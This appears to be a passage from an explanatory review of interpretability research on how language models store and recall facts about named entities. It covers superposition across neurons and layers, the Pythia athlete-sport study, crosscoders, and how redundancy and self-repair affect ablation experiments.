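Names are likely candidates for this kind of sharing. English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, most of them about a particular entity, so even a model with half a million MLP neurons can't have a separate neuron for every entity in its training data. It also uses those neurons for grammar, code and arithmetic. But only a few of these entities appear in any one text, and features interfere mainly when they are active at the same time, so those that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference.

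### How much noise overlap adds

Suppose that every entity has its own direction in the residual stream, a random vector of length 1. The overlap between two such vectors is their dot product. It averages zero, and its typical size is:

$$|u \cdot v| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. If we rotate the space so that $u$ points along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

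In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-2 7B, the typical overlap is about 0.016. If the feature for Angela Merkel is active with a strength of 1 and one other feature is equally active, a reading along Merkel's direction will be off by about 0.016. With $k$ other active features, some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel:

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

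A hundred other features therefore add noise of about 0.16. This is small compared with the signal of 1, but the model has to rule out every entity that is absent. Suppose it counts an entity as present when the reading exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a hundred active features will push about 700 of every million absent entities over that threshold, while ten will push practically none over it. A hundred is a realistic number, since the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B use about that many latents at a time.

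The directions in a trained model aren't random. Training can move features apart if confusing them causes errors, and related entities may overlap more than chance would predict. Such overlap could partly explain why Phi-2, given the vector for one Italian football manager, wrote the name of another.

The calculation applies to directions in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. MLP neurons are different because each applies its activation function separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that this makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. Researchers therefore have to test whether neurons share features.

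### Eight people and six neurons

A small hand-built network shows how neurons can share the work of recognising names. It has to accept the names of eight famous athletes and reject mismatched ones such as "Peyton Ruth". It has a separate input for each first name and each surname, but only six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. The activation of neuron $j$ is:

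$$a_j = \max(0,\; f_j + s_j - 1)$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 if the first name belongs to one of the neuron's four athletes and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is defined the same way for the surname. The neuron is therefore active only if both parts of the name match its group. The network adds the six activations, subtracts 2.5, and classifies the name as famous if the result is positive.

| Input | Active neurons | Score | Output |
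|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | famous |
| Michael Jordan | 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | not famous |

Neuron 1 responds to a group of names that includes Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It responds just as strongly to "Peyton Ruth" as to "Peyton Manning", because "Peyton", "Ruth" and "Manning" all belong to its group. Neuron 3 also responds equally to both names. The network gets the right answer only because "Peyton Ruth" doesn't activate a third neuron. Manning corresponds to the combination of neurons 1, 3 and 5 rather than to any single neuron.

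The combinations work like binary codes. Each athlete has a code of three digits, and for each digit one neuron covers the athletes with a 1 and another covers those with a 0. The number of neurons needed for $n$ people is therefore:

$$N = 2 \log_2 n$$

Four people need four neurons, so sharing saves nothing. But 64 people need only 12, and a million would need about 40.

These figures make superposition look more efficient than it is. The network has a separate input for every name, so the number of weights grows faster than the number of people, from 96 for eight people to 1,536 for 64. In a language model, the embeddings of names already overlap before they reach any neuron. The simple code also requires each first name and surname to belong to only one person, whereas a real model has to handle many people named Michael.

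When researchers trained a six-neuron network on this task, it used the method only in part. Some of its neurons instead formed pairs that work by cancellation. Each first name has a number and the matching surname has the opposite number, such as +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth", or +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". "Babe Ruth" adds up to zero, so both neurons in the pair stay inactive. "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1, so one of them activates, which counts against the name.

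Two such neurons can recognise any number of people, again as long as nobody shares a name. A search for neurons that respond to Babe Ruth would find neither, because both are inactive when the name is correct. But a language model could hardly rely on this method alone, because both neurons output zero for every famous person, so later layers couldn't use them to determine which sport Ruth played.

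### Word pairs in real models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for shared neurons in Pythia models by testing 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. It searched for neurons that responded to a phrase but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that seemed to fit this description almost perfectly. But the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider sample of text.

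One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects German word fragments.

Combinations of these neurons were much more specific than the individual neurons. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each responded even more strongly to some other inputs. The sum of their activations still separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. The hand-built network uses the same principle, but this model learned it from ordinary text.

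The weights provide indirect evidence that such sharing is common in early layers. In an idealised model of this sharing, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, which keep them inactive until several parts of a pattern occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found this combination of weights and biases most clearly in the first quarter of the layers.

Word pairs can share neurons unusually easily because only one pair can end at a given token. Names are similar, since two different names rarely end at the same token. A signal that the text is French, by contrast, has to remain active alongside almost everything else the text contains. The same study found middle-layer neurons that appeared to be dedicated to French. Removing one of them raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters,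 but by only 0.2 percent in the model with 6.9 billion.

### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an attempt to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task competently, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They prompted the model for each athlete's sport after giving a golfer as an example. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

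The team first removed as much of the model as it could without losing the answer:

1. At the end of the prompt, a few attention heads extract the sport from the last token of the name. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear map, derived from the weights of the most important head. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.
2. The same map could read the sport much earlier, with about 90 percent accuracy after layer 6. It also worked nearly as well when the model had read only the athlete's name, so the rest of the prompt matters little at this stage.
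3. Attention from layer 2 onwards made little difference to the lookup. By then, the model has already brought the parts of the name together.
4. For names of two tokens, the input to layer 2 is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.

The remaining five MLP layers, 2 to 6, turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport. They end about 22 percent of the way through the original model. On a filtered set of athletes, they produced the right sport 86 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. These layers came from ordinary training, so they were a real example of recall that was small enough to analyze in detail.

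The layers can't simply add up evidence from the two names. For any linear function $g$ of the summed vectors:

$$g(\text{Michael Jordan}) + g(\text{Tim Duncan}) = g(\text{Michael Duncan}) + g(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. A linear function of first and last names that gave both of them high basketball scores would also have to give a high score to "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan" or both. The neurons' activation functions therefore have to respond to the combination of names.

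### Do neurons combine the names in one step?

The simplest explanation that still allows neurons to be shared is that many neurons each detect certain full names directly and write all the model's stored facts about those athletes. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this explanation.

If every neuron works directly from the two name vectors, the five layers should operate in parallel. The team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what the earlier layer passes to the later one with its average, while leaving the earlier layer's direct effect on the later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connections from layer 2 were cut. The layers therefore build on one another instead of repeating the same lookup. However, the team acknowledges that layer 2 might change all name vectors in some fixed way that later layers have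 learned to depend on, without computing anything about the athlete.

The idea also predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college state, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. It replaced the activation of each neuron in the five layers with its average, one neuron at a time, and compared the effects on different facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

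This result is also some evidence against an entity cell for Jordan in Pythia. Such a neuron should have affected most of the nine facts, and the team would probably have noticed a large shared effect in the scatter plots they checked. But the result covers only one person in one model from 2023, and other models may represent people differently.

The last prediction is that neurons that directly influence the answer should combine the two names themselves. To measure this, the team compared a neuron's activation $a$ on four kinds of name:

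$$\text{excess} = a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Keith Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael Smith}) + a(\text{Keith Smith})$$

"Keith" and "Smith" represent averages over many other names. If the neuron is active only for the full name, the excess is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If it only adds up evidence from each part, the excess is zero. The team then checked how much of this excess arose in the neuron's activation function and how much was already in its input. The activation function's median share was about 23 percent, so most of the combining had usually happened in earlier layers.

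### Codes first, facts later?

Under the other main hypothesis, early layers would turn each name into an almost random code that barely overlaps with any other, even if the names share a token. Later layers would then link the codes to sports. Computer scientists call the first step hashing, and Google DeepMind calls the hypothesis "hash and lookup". Hashing would solve the problem with Tim Jordan, since his code would have almost nothing in common with Michael Jordan's.

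MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1. Linear probes could predict the sport with increasing accuracy throughout the early layers, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Both results contradict pure hashing, which would treat famous and unknown names alike and contain no readable information about sport.

The layers broke up the additive structure of the names. The team measured how far MLP outputs departed from the equation for linear functions, on a scale where 100 percent means that no linear structure is left. Most layers scored 60 to 70 percent. The residual stream rose from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6.

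A mixed version, in which early layers mostly create codes but also add some information about sport, fits all of this, but it would also fit almost any other result. In one test, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, then checked whether one neuron could still pick out baseball players. The neuron did slightly better than chance, which seemed to show that it responded to individual people. The team later realised that noise in the vectors can let a shared "baseball" component survive the procedure.

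### One useful neuron and a negative result

The neuron in that test was in layer 5 and was the clearest one the team found. When a random baseball player was compared with a random other athlete, its activation was higher for the baseball player 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559.

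Part of the neuron's role was to strengthen information about baseball that was already in the residual stream. It also responded to some apparently unrelated text, including "External" in "External Links". So even the best example represented a group of people and probably had other roles.

The team said it had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the five layers. It ruled out some simple explanations but found none that accounted for the neurons' behaviour. One difficulty was that the layers contain about 50,000 neurons, while the study used only 1,500 facts, so many explanations could fit the data.

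The team also suspects that the early layers may contain few meaningful intermediate steps. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to memorise each fact separately. Nothing in training favours an arrangement with meaningful steps over a messy one that works equally well. The team recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table for names and studying the vectors they produce.

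### Networks that store facts by design

A more recent approach constructs a network instead of decoding a trained one. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated weights for MLPs that link any set of input vectors to chosen answers. The MLP stores a fact correctly if its output matches the vector for the right answer better than the vector for any other.

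The obvious design uses one neuron per fact. A much more economical one works in two stages. The neurons first turn the input into a short code, and a linear layer then expands the code into an output that points to the right answer. The code can be short because random projections roughly preserve the differences between vectors, even in far fewer dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, the number of neurons required is:

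$$h \sim \frac{K \log V}{\rho^2\, d}$$

Here $K$ is the number of facts, $V$ is the number of possible answers and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Dugan and colleagues call $\rho$ decodability, and it is lower when the answers' vectors are packed closely together. With 4,096 dimensions and a thousand possible answers, $d$ is nearly 600 times as large as $\log V$. A model could therefore store the facts with far fewer than one neuron per fact, even if the omitted constants are sizeable.

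In the general version of this design, some weights are random and others come from solving a system of equations that includes every fact, so each neuron usually contributes to every answer. Someone who knew exactly how the network was built could still find no neuron for any particular fact.

This doesn't mean that language models use the same design. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as the constructed ones, though both parameter counts grew at the same rate with the number of facts. Decodability also predicted the required size of both kinds of network very well. A fully shared design is therefore efficient enough to explain how storage grows, but trained networks must differ in details that make them more efficient.

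Dugan and colleagues also found that a method for packing more facts into the MLPs made them harder to use inside a small transformer, because a small change in the input could change their output sharply. In a language model, an MLP's input always contains other active features, so the MLP may have to leave more space between facts than the storage limit alone would require.

### Features written in instalments

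Layers can also share features. Because every MLP block adds to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers can act almost like two halves of one larger layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They suggest that it arises naturally when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

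Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each write a third of the information that identifies Merkel, as mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length. A researcher who analyses each layer's output separately will find three different directions, all active at her name, and may count them as three features. In the residual stream, the combined vector changes direction as each layer adds its part. After layer 5, its cosine similarity to the vector after layer 3 is only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so the two could easily look like different features.

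Even a feature that doesn't change from layer to layer can be counted repeatedly. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features exist in five successive layers and combine to form a third, which exists in the last three. Analyzing each layer separately would give a list of 13 features instead of three.

Their solution is a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once:

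$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell\, x^\ell + b\right) \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = D_\ell f + b_\ell$$

The first formula combines the residual stream vectors $x^\ell$ from all the layers into one list of feature activations $f$. The second uses that list to reconstruct the vector at each layer. The matrices $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ differ between layers, so a single feature can have a different direction in each layer.

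In an 18-layer model, most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer, and their strength often rose and fell gradually around it. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still changed substantially. This pattern would be expected if several layers each wrote part of a feature. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits a simpler process, in which one layer produces a feature and later layers amplify it.

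In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found that crosscoders can also overstate how many layers a feature uses. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of models such as GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the reconstruction weights, a typical feature was spread over more than seven of the eight layers. But when they set the input from one layer at a time to zero, they found that the feature's activation depended on only about two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends crosscoders for distinguishing features that persist from those that later layers modify, but the reconstruction weights alone are evidently not enough to do this.

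Demou and colleagues then changed the training method, partly by hiding random layers from the crosscoder. This roughly doubled the number of layers on which a feature depended, and the new features more often corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as US states. However, this training favours features that can be read from several layers, so the increase doesn't show how the model itself produces them. The study also covered only middle layers, while models do most of the joining and identifying of names in earlier layers.

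Cross-layer transcoders carry a different risk, which is that they can skip steps in a computation. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In a toy network that computed its answer in two steps, such a transcoder reproduced every output correctly but produced the final result directly from first-layer features, as if the two layers had worked in parallel. Cutting the connection between the real layers broke the network, which showed that the second step depended on the first.

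Something similar may happen in language models. In Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the model's predictions to features in the first two layers, while separate transcoders for each layer spread the contributions fairly evenly. Nobody knows the true division, but a cross-layer transcoder could make a model seem to recognise an entity earlier than it does. The athlete study's test is a useful check because it cut connections between layers in the model itself.

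### Searches, ablations and probes

A search for the neuron that responds best to a name will return a result even if neurons are shared. In the hand-built network, a search for Babe Ruth would find neurons 1, 2 and 3, which all respond to his name every time. The score used to search for entity cells can also pick out shared neurons. Finding out what else activates a neuron requires testing it on a broad sample of other names and ordinary text.

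Ablation can make a shared neuron look dedicated to one entity. Removing neuron 1 from the hand-built network lowers Babe Ruth's score from 0.5 to −0.5, so the network no longer recognises him. Michael Jordan's score stays at 0.5 because he doesn't activate that neuron. With Jordan as the only control, neuron 1 would look like a Babe Ruth neuron, even though removing it also affects Manning, Messi and Williams. The best controls are therefore other entities that activate the same neuron.

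Artificially strong activation can mislead in a similar way. Neuron 1 normally contributes 1 to the score, which isn't enough without two other neurons. If an experimenter sets its activation to 3, the score reaches 0.5 without any name in the input. The neuron is then sufficient to produce the output "famous", but only at a strength it never reaches in normal use.

In larger networks, removing one of many contributing neurons may leave the model's top answer unchanged. When Google DeepMind cut connections between layers, it found much clearer effects on loss than on accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the damage crosses a threshold. An experiment that counts only wrong answers can therefore miss neurons that make a small contribution.

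Probes work better with shared neurons because they can combine evidence from many of them. But a probe's success doesn't show how those neurons represent a feature. If a probe on one neuron fails and a probe on three succeeds, the three might share the feature through superposition, or each might represent a simpler feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a living female football player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". Each neuron would then have a clear meaning, but none would identify the player on its own.

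### Which entities might have their own neuron

A model that uses superposition can still have dedicated neurons. In toy models, the most common and important features tend to have their own dimension or neuron, while rarer ones share. Sharing helps only when the benefit of fitting in more features outweighs the errors it causes, and those errors matter most for features that are often active. Barack Obama and Paris are therefore more likely to have dedicated neurons than Pietro Mennea.

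Entities with many stored facts are also better candidates for a dedicated neuron. A neuron in a model with 4,096 dimensions has at least 8,192 weights, which is a lot to use for storing one athlete's sport. Using that many weights is more reasonable if the neuron identifies someone about whom the model stores hundreds of facts, since later layers can use the same signal for all of them.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that some facts about people, such as their occupation, became readable from a single neuron only in larger models, which have more neurons available. A larger model still may not have one neuron per famous person, because it also learns about more people and can split a broad feature across several specialised neurons.

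The search for entity cells covered 200 popular entities, which were the most likely to have dedicated neurons. If superposition determines which entities have dedicated neurons, the share of entities with a selective neuron should fall steadily as names become rarer, even among names the model can identify correctly.

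## How redundancy affects what experiments see

Models often give the right answer even after researchers remove or bypass some of their layers. Those layers may have nothing to do with the fact, or the model may be redundant, so that other components can supply the same information. Redundancy can take three forms:

- Shared work: several layers add the same information in an ordinary run, and together they add more than the model needs.
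- A backup: a component adds little in an ordinary run but contributes more when damage elsewhere leaves something missing.
- An unused route: some layers could produce the answer, but only if an experimenter gives them a vector that they wouldn't otherwise receive.

Suppose components A and B can each supply enough information for the model to recall "German". If both always contribute, removing either one has no effect, but removing both breaks recall. The results are the same if B is a backup that acts only when A is missing. Researchers therefore can't distinguish these cases with knockouts alone and also have to measure what B contributes before and after removing A.

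| Role of B | B's contribution in an ordinary run | B's contribution after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | large | about the same |
| Backup | small | large |
| Unused route | small | small, unless the experimenter also changes B's input |

The alternative paths Hochman and colleagues found could be any of the three, because skipping layers both damages the model and changes what the later layer receives.

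### Ten layers and a threshold of six

Suppose ten layers each add one unit of evidence for Merkel at the end of her name, and the model answers "German" if the total is at least six. The table shows the results of removing layers and of patching their outputs into a run about Bill Gates that contains no evidence for Merkel.

| Experiment | Units of evidence | Answers "German"? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 10 | yes |
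| Remove any one layer | 9 | yes |
| Remove any four layers | 6 | yes |
| Remove any five layers | 5 | no |
| Patch any one layer's output into the Gates run | 1 | no |
| Patch any five outputs into the Gates run | 5 | no |
| Patch any six outputs into the Gates run | 6 | yes |

If ten layers each supply a tenth of the evidence, knocking out or patching one layer at a time would wrongly suggest that no layer contributes. Only experiments that knock out or patch several layers together can show that they all do, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. There are 252 ways to choose five layers from ten, and more than 200,000 ways to choose five from 32.

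Patching the whole residual stream, by contrast, can make a single layer seem to store the fact. Suppose the experimenter copies Merkel's vector into the Gates run after each layer in turn and stops later layers from adding more evidence about her. The answer changes to "German" at layer 6, although layer 6 adds no more than any other layer.

The search for minimal computation paths would also mislead here. Locking the vector shows that the answer is available after layer 6, so the primary path is layers 1 to 6. Without that limit, the search skips as many early layers as it can and finds layers 5 to 10. These are only two of the 210 possible sets of six layers, but they look like a main route and a deeper alternative.

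The paths that Hochman and colleagues found in real models may partly reflect the same effect. The alternative paths were longer than the primary ones, which wouldn't be expected if every layer contributed equally but could happen if later layers each add less.

The choice of measurement matters as well. A model converts scores called logits into probabilities, and a large change in a logit can barely affect a probability that is already close to 1. Suppose the probability of "German" depends on the units of evidence $u$ as follows:

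$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(u - 5.5)}}$$

Removing one layer lowers the probability of "German" from 99.99 to 99.91 percent, which an experimenter could easily miss. The logit advantage of "German" over the alternatives falls from 9 to 7, so the layer's contribution is easier to detect in logits than in accuracy or probability.

### Self-repair at the end of the prompt

Evidence that models compensate for damage comes mainly from experiments in 2023 and 2024. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran the 32-layer model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

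McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. But later layers can also compensate. When attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

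Late MLP blocks compensated differently, by lowering the top answer's logit less after the ablation than they did in an ordinary run. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation. Nearly all of the response there came from MLP blocks.

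Only the response of attention layer 20 resembles a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example that explains what the MLP blocks do. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The model seems to have repaired 70 percent of the damage, although it has no second source for the missing information.

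Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text from the Pile. They measured self-repair as:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even raised the logit.

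### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP block after them. The cause is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

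Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ rather than $-0.5$, although no other component has changed its output.

On the tokens where a head mattered most, normalisation made up for around 30 percent of its direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because extreme values make the percentages hard to average. They also found that the type of ablation matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on every token when they replaced it with zero.

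They therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed. Several of the experiments on names, including the knockouts by Geva and colleagues and by Choe and colleagues, zero-ablated multiple blocks at once, so normalisation could have strengthened whatever remained in the stream.

Part of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head repaired at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

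### Does the same happen at names?

These experiments measured effects on the model's next prediction, mostly at the end of a prompt. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the word after "Merkel" is "is", and the model predicts "German" one token later. A component that adds facts about Merkel at her name may have no direct effect on either prediction, so the existing measurements of self-repair would not detect a backup for it.

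Normalisation works the same way at every position, so removing a block's output at a name can strengthen the other information there too. It is less clear whether later layers also replace missing information about the entity.

More recently, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream at nearly all positions in ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

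The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which include the layers where models process names. It was more common at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words, but even at the word "sustainability" it appeared in an average of 7.6 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output. When they doubled it, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output tended to point partly in the missing direction, especially in early layers. This is evidence that early layers can respond to damage at positions other than the end of a prompt. But the restored direction might carry grammar or general features of the text instead of the entity's identity. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that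 never occurs in normal use.

A more direct test would remove what layer 4 adds at "Merkel", then check whether later layers add more information about her language than they do without the removal. The linear maps from Hernandez and colleagues could measure that information for relations where the maps work well.

Some steps may have less backup than others. Rushing and Nanda noticed, but did not test systematically, that attention heads attending to the previous token don't seem to be subject to self-repair. Early attention to preceding tokens helps join the parts of a name, so damage to that step might be harder to make up for than damage to fact recall.

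### Adding up different kinds of evidence

Components can also work together without being interchangeable. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms at the end of the prompt that each raise the logit of "Italy":

- Subject heads draw on the name and add facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
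- Relation heads draw on "country of" and favour many countries, whichever landmark the prompt mentions.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP blocks favour many possible answers of the right type.

Subject heads add some facts even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One still favours "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. The answer then depends on which word gets the highest total. Made-up numbers show how this works:

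| Possible answer | From subject heads | From relation heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing either group leaves "Italy" tied with a wrong answer, so both are necessary here. This differs from the ten-layer example, in which any unit can replace any other. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive only if its components have clearly different outputs, which excludes identical contributions.

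An experiment can still miss one of the groups. If a researcher measures only the difference between the model's scores for "Italy" and "Spain", the relation heads seem to contribute nothing, because they raise both scores equally. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier studies of model circuits for measuring only part of a task in this way.

Experiments that swap one name for another have the same limit. The question still makes languages likely answers, so the name only has to supply enough information to make "German" more likely than other languages. This could help explain why Hochman and colleagues recovered an entity's full name from so few of their paths.

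Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. However, they describe how models combine information at the end of the prompt, after much of the processing at the name has happened.

### Does dropout cause redundancy?

Morand and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why no single block outside the first layer seemed essential to Phi-2's representation of a name. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. A network that depends on one component will sometimes lose it, so training should favour networks in which other components can do the same work.

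McGrath and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against dropout as a general explanation for self-repair. The Chinchilla model they studied showed self-repair even though it was trained without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still increase redundancy in models that use it, and the Chinchilla result concerns the end of the prompt rather than the name.

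Morand and colleagues studied six Pythia models, Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3, but they don't report which were trained with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues note that Phi-3's architecture includes dropout blocks, as GPT-2's does, but they don't give the dropout rate, and a block with a rate of zero has no effect. The results for Phi-2 therefore can't show whether dropout is responsible.

Dropout might even reduce one form of compensation, the partial reversals between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues found these reversals in every model family they studied except GPT-2 and Phi, and they suggest dropout as a possible reason. If layer 4 routinely cancels part of what layer 3 writes, randomly removing parts of either output during training would leave errors, so dropout could discourage this cancellation. But these two families differ from the others in more than dropout, and Rushing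 and Nanda also found self-repair in GPT-2.

A proper test would compare two models that are identical except that only one was trained with dropout. Researchers could count how many layers they have to remove at a name before each model stops giving a fact correctly, and measure whether the remaining layers contribute more after the others are removed.

### Other possible causes

Residual connections make models tolerant of missing layers, because what earlier layers added stays in the stream. McGrath and colleagues point to earlier research that found image classifiers with residual connections behaved like collections of shallower networks. These connections make it easier for several layers to share work, but they don't explain why a model would learn to add the same information more than once.

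Overlapping features provide a possible reason. Suppose each layer detects Merkel with a signal of 1 and a random error of typical size $\sigma$, caused by other features. If the errors are independent, adding the results from $n$ layers gives:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Ten layers would therefore be about three times as reliable as one. The real benefit is probably smaller, because all the layers read the same residual stream and some of their errors will coincide. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause of the Hydra effect, but they don't test it.

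Training rewards confidence as well as correct answers. In the ten-layer example, six units are enough to produce the right answer, but they give it a probability of only 73 percent. Four more units raise this to almost 100 percent, which reduces the training loss even though those units look unnecessary in a test of accuracy.

This pressure recurs often for common entities. Each time a text about Merkel contains the word "German", training can adjust every layer that might make that word more likely. Frequent names should therefore have more redundancy than rare ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how many layers they have to remove before the model stops recalling facts about each group, using only facts that the intact model recalls with similar confidence.

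McGrath and colleagues conjecture that redundancy has another cause, which they call natural dropout. If training occasionally breaks a component, a model with backups will lose less performance. This could happen even in models trained without deliberate dropout.

Backups might also be a side effect of how layers divide tasks. Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that each layer improves the model's current guess. If an early head has already done a task, it may leave a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. If that early head is removed, a later head could do the task instead. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its input reduced that head's contribution, as this idea predicts. But other heads showed the opposite response, so the explanation can't cover every component.

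### Hidden mechanisms and exaggerated ones

Redundancy can hide a mechanism that is confined to one place. Suppose a single neuron in layer 2 normally identifies Merkel, and layer 6 identifies her only if that neuron fails. Removing the neuron doesn't change the answer, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that no single neuron identifies her in an ordinary run.

To find the backup, the researcher could remove the neuron and look for later components whose contribution increases. The researcher could then remove the neuron again while holding layer 6 at its output from the ordinary run. If recall fails, layer 6 was compensating. In the ten-layer example, holding any other layer at its normal output would make no difference, because the remaining nine units are enough.

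Holding every later layer fixed would be less informative. If layer 3 uses the neuron's signal to add "German", layer 3's saved output already contains that answer, so the model would still recall it even though the neuron was necessary.

Strong injections can lead to the opposite error. Suppose the prompt in the ten-layer example contains no name, so the total is zero. Injecting one layer's normal output at six times its usual strength supplies all the evidence the model needs. Any of the ten layers would pass this test, but a researcher who tried only one might conclude that it alone identifies Merkel.

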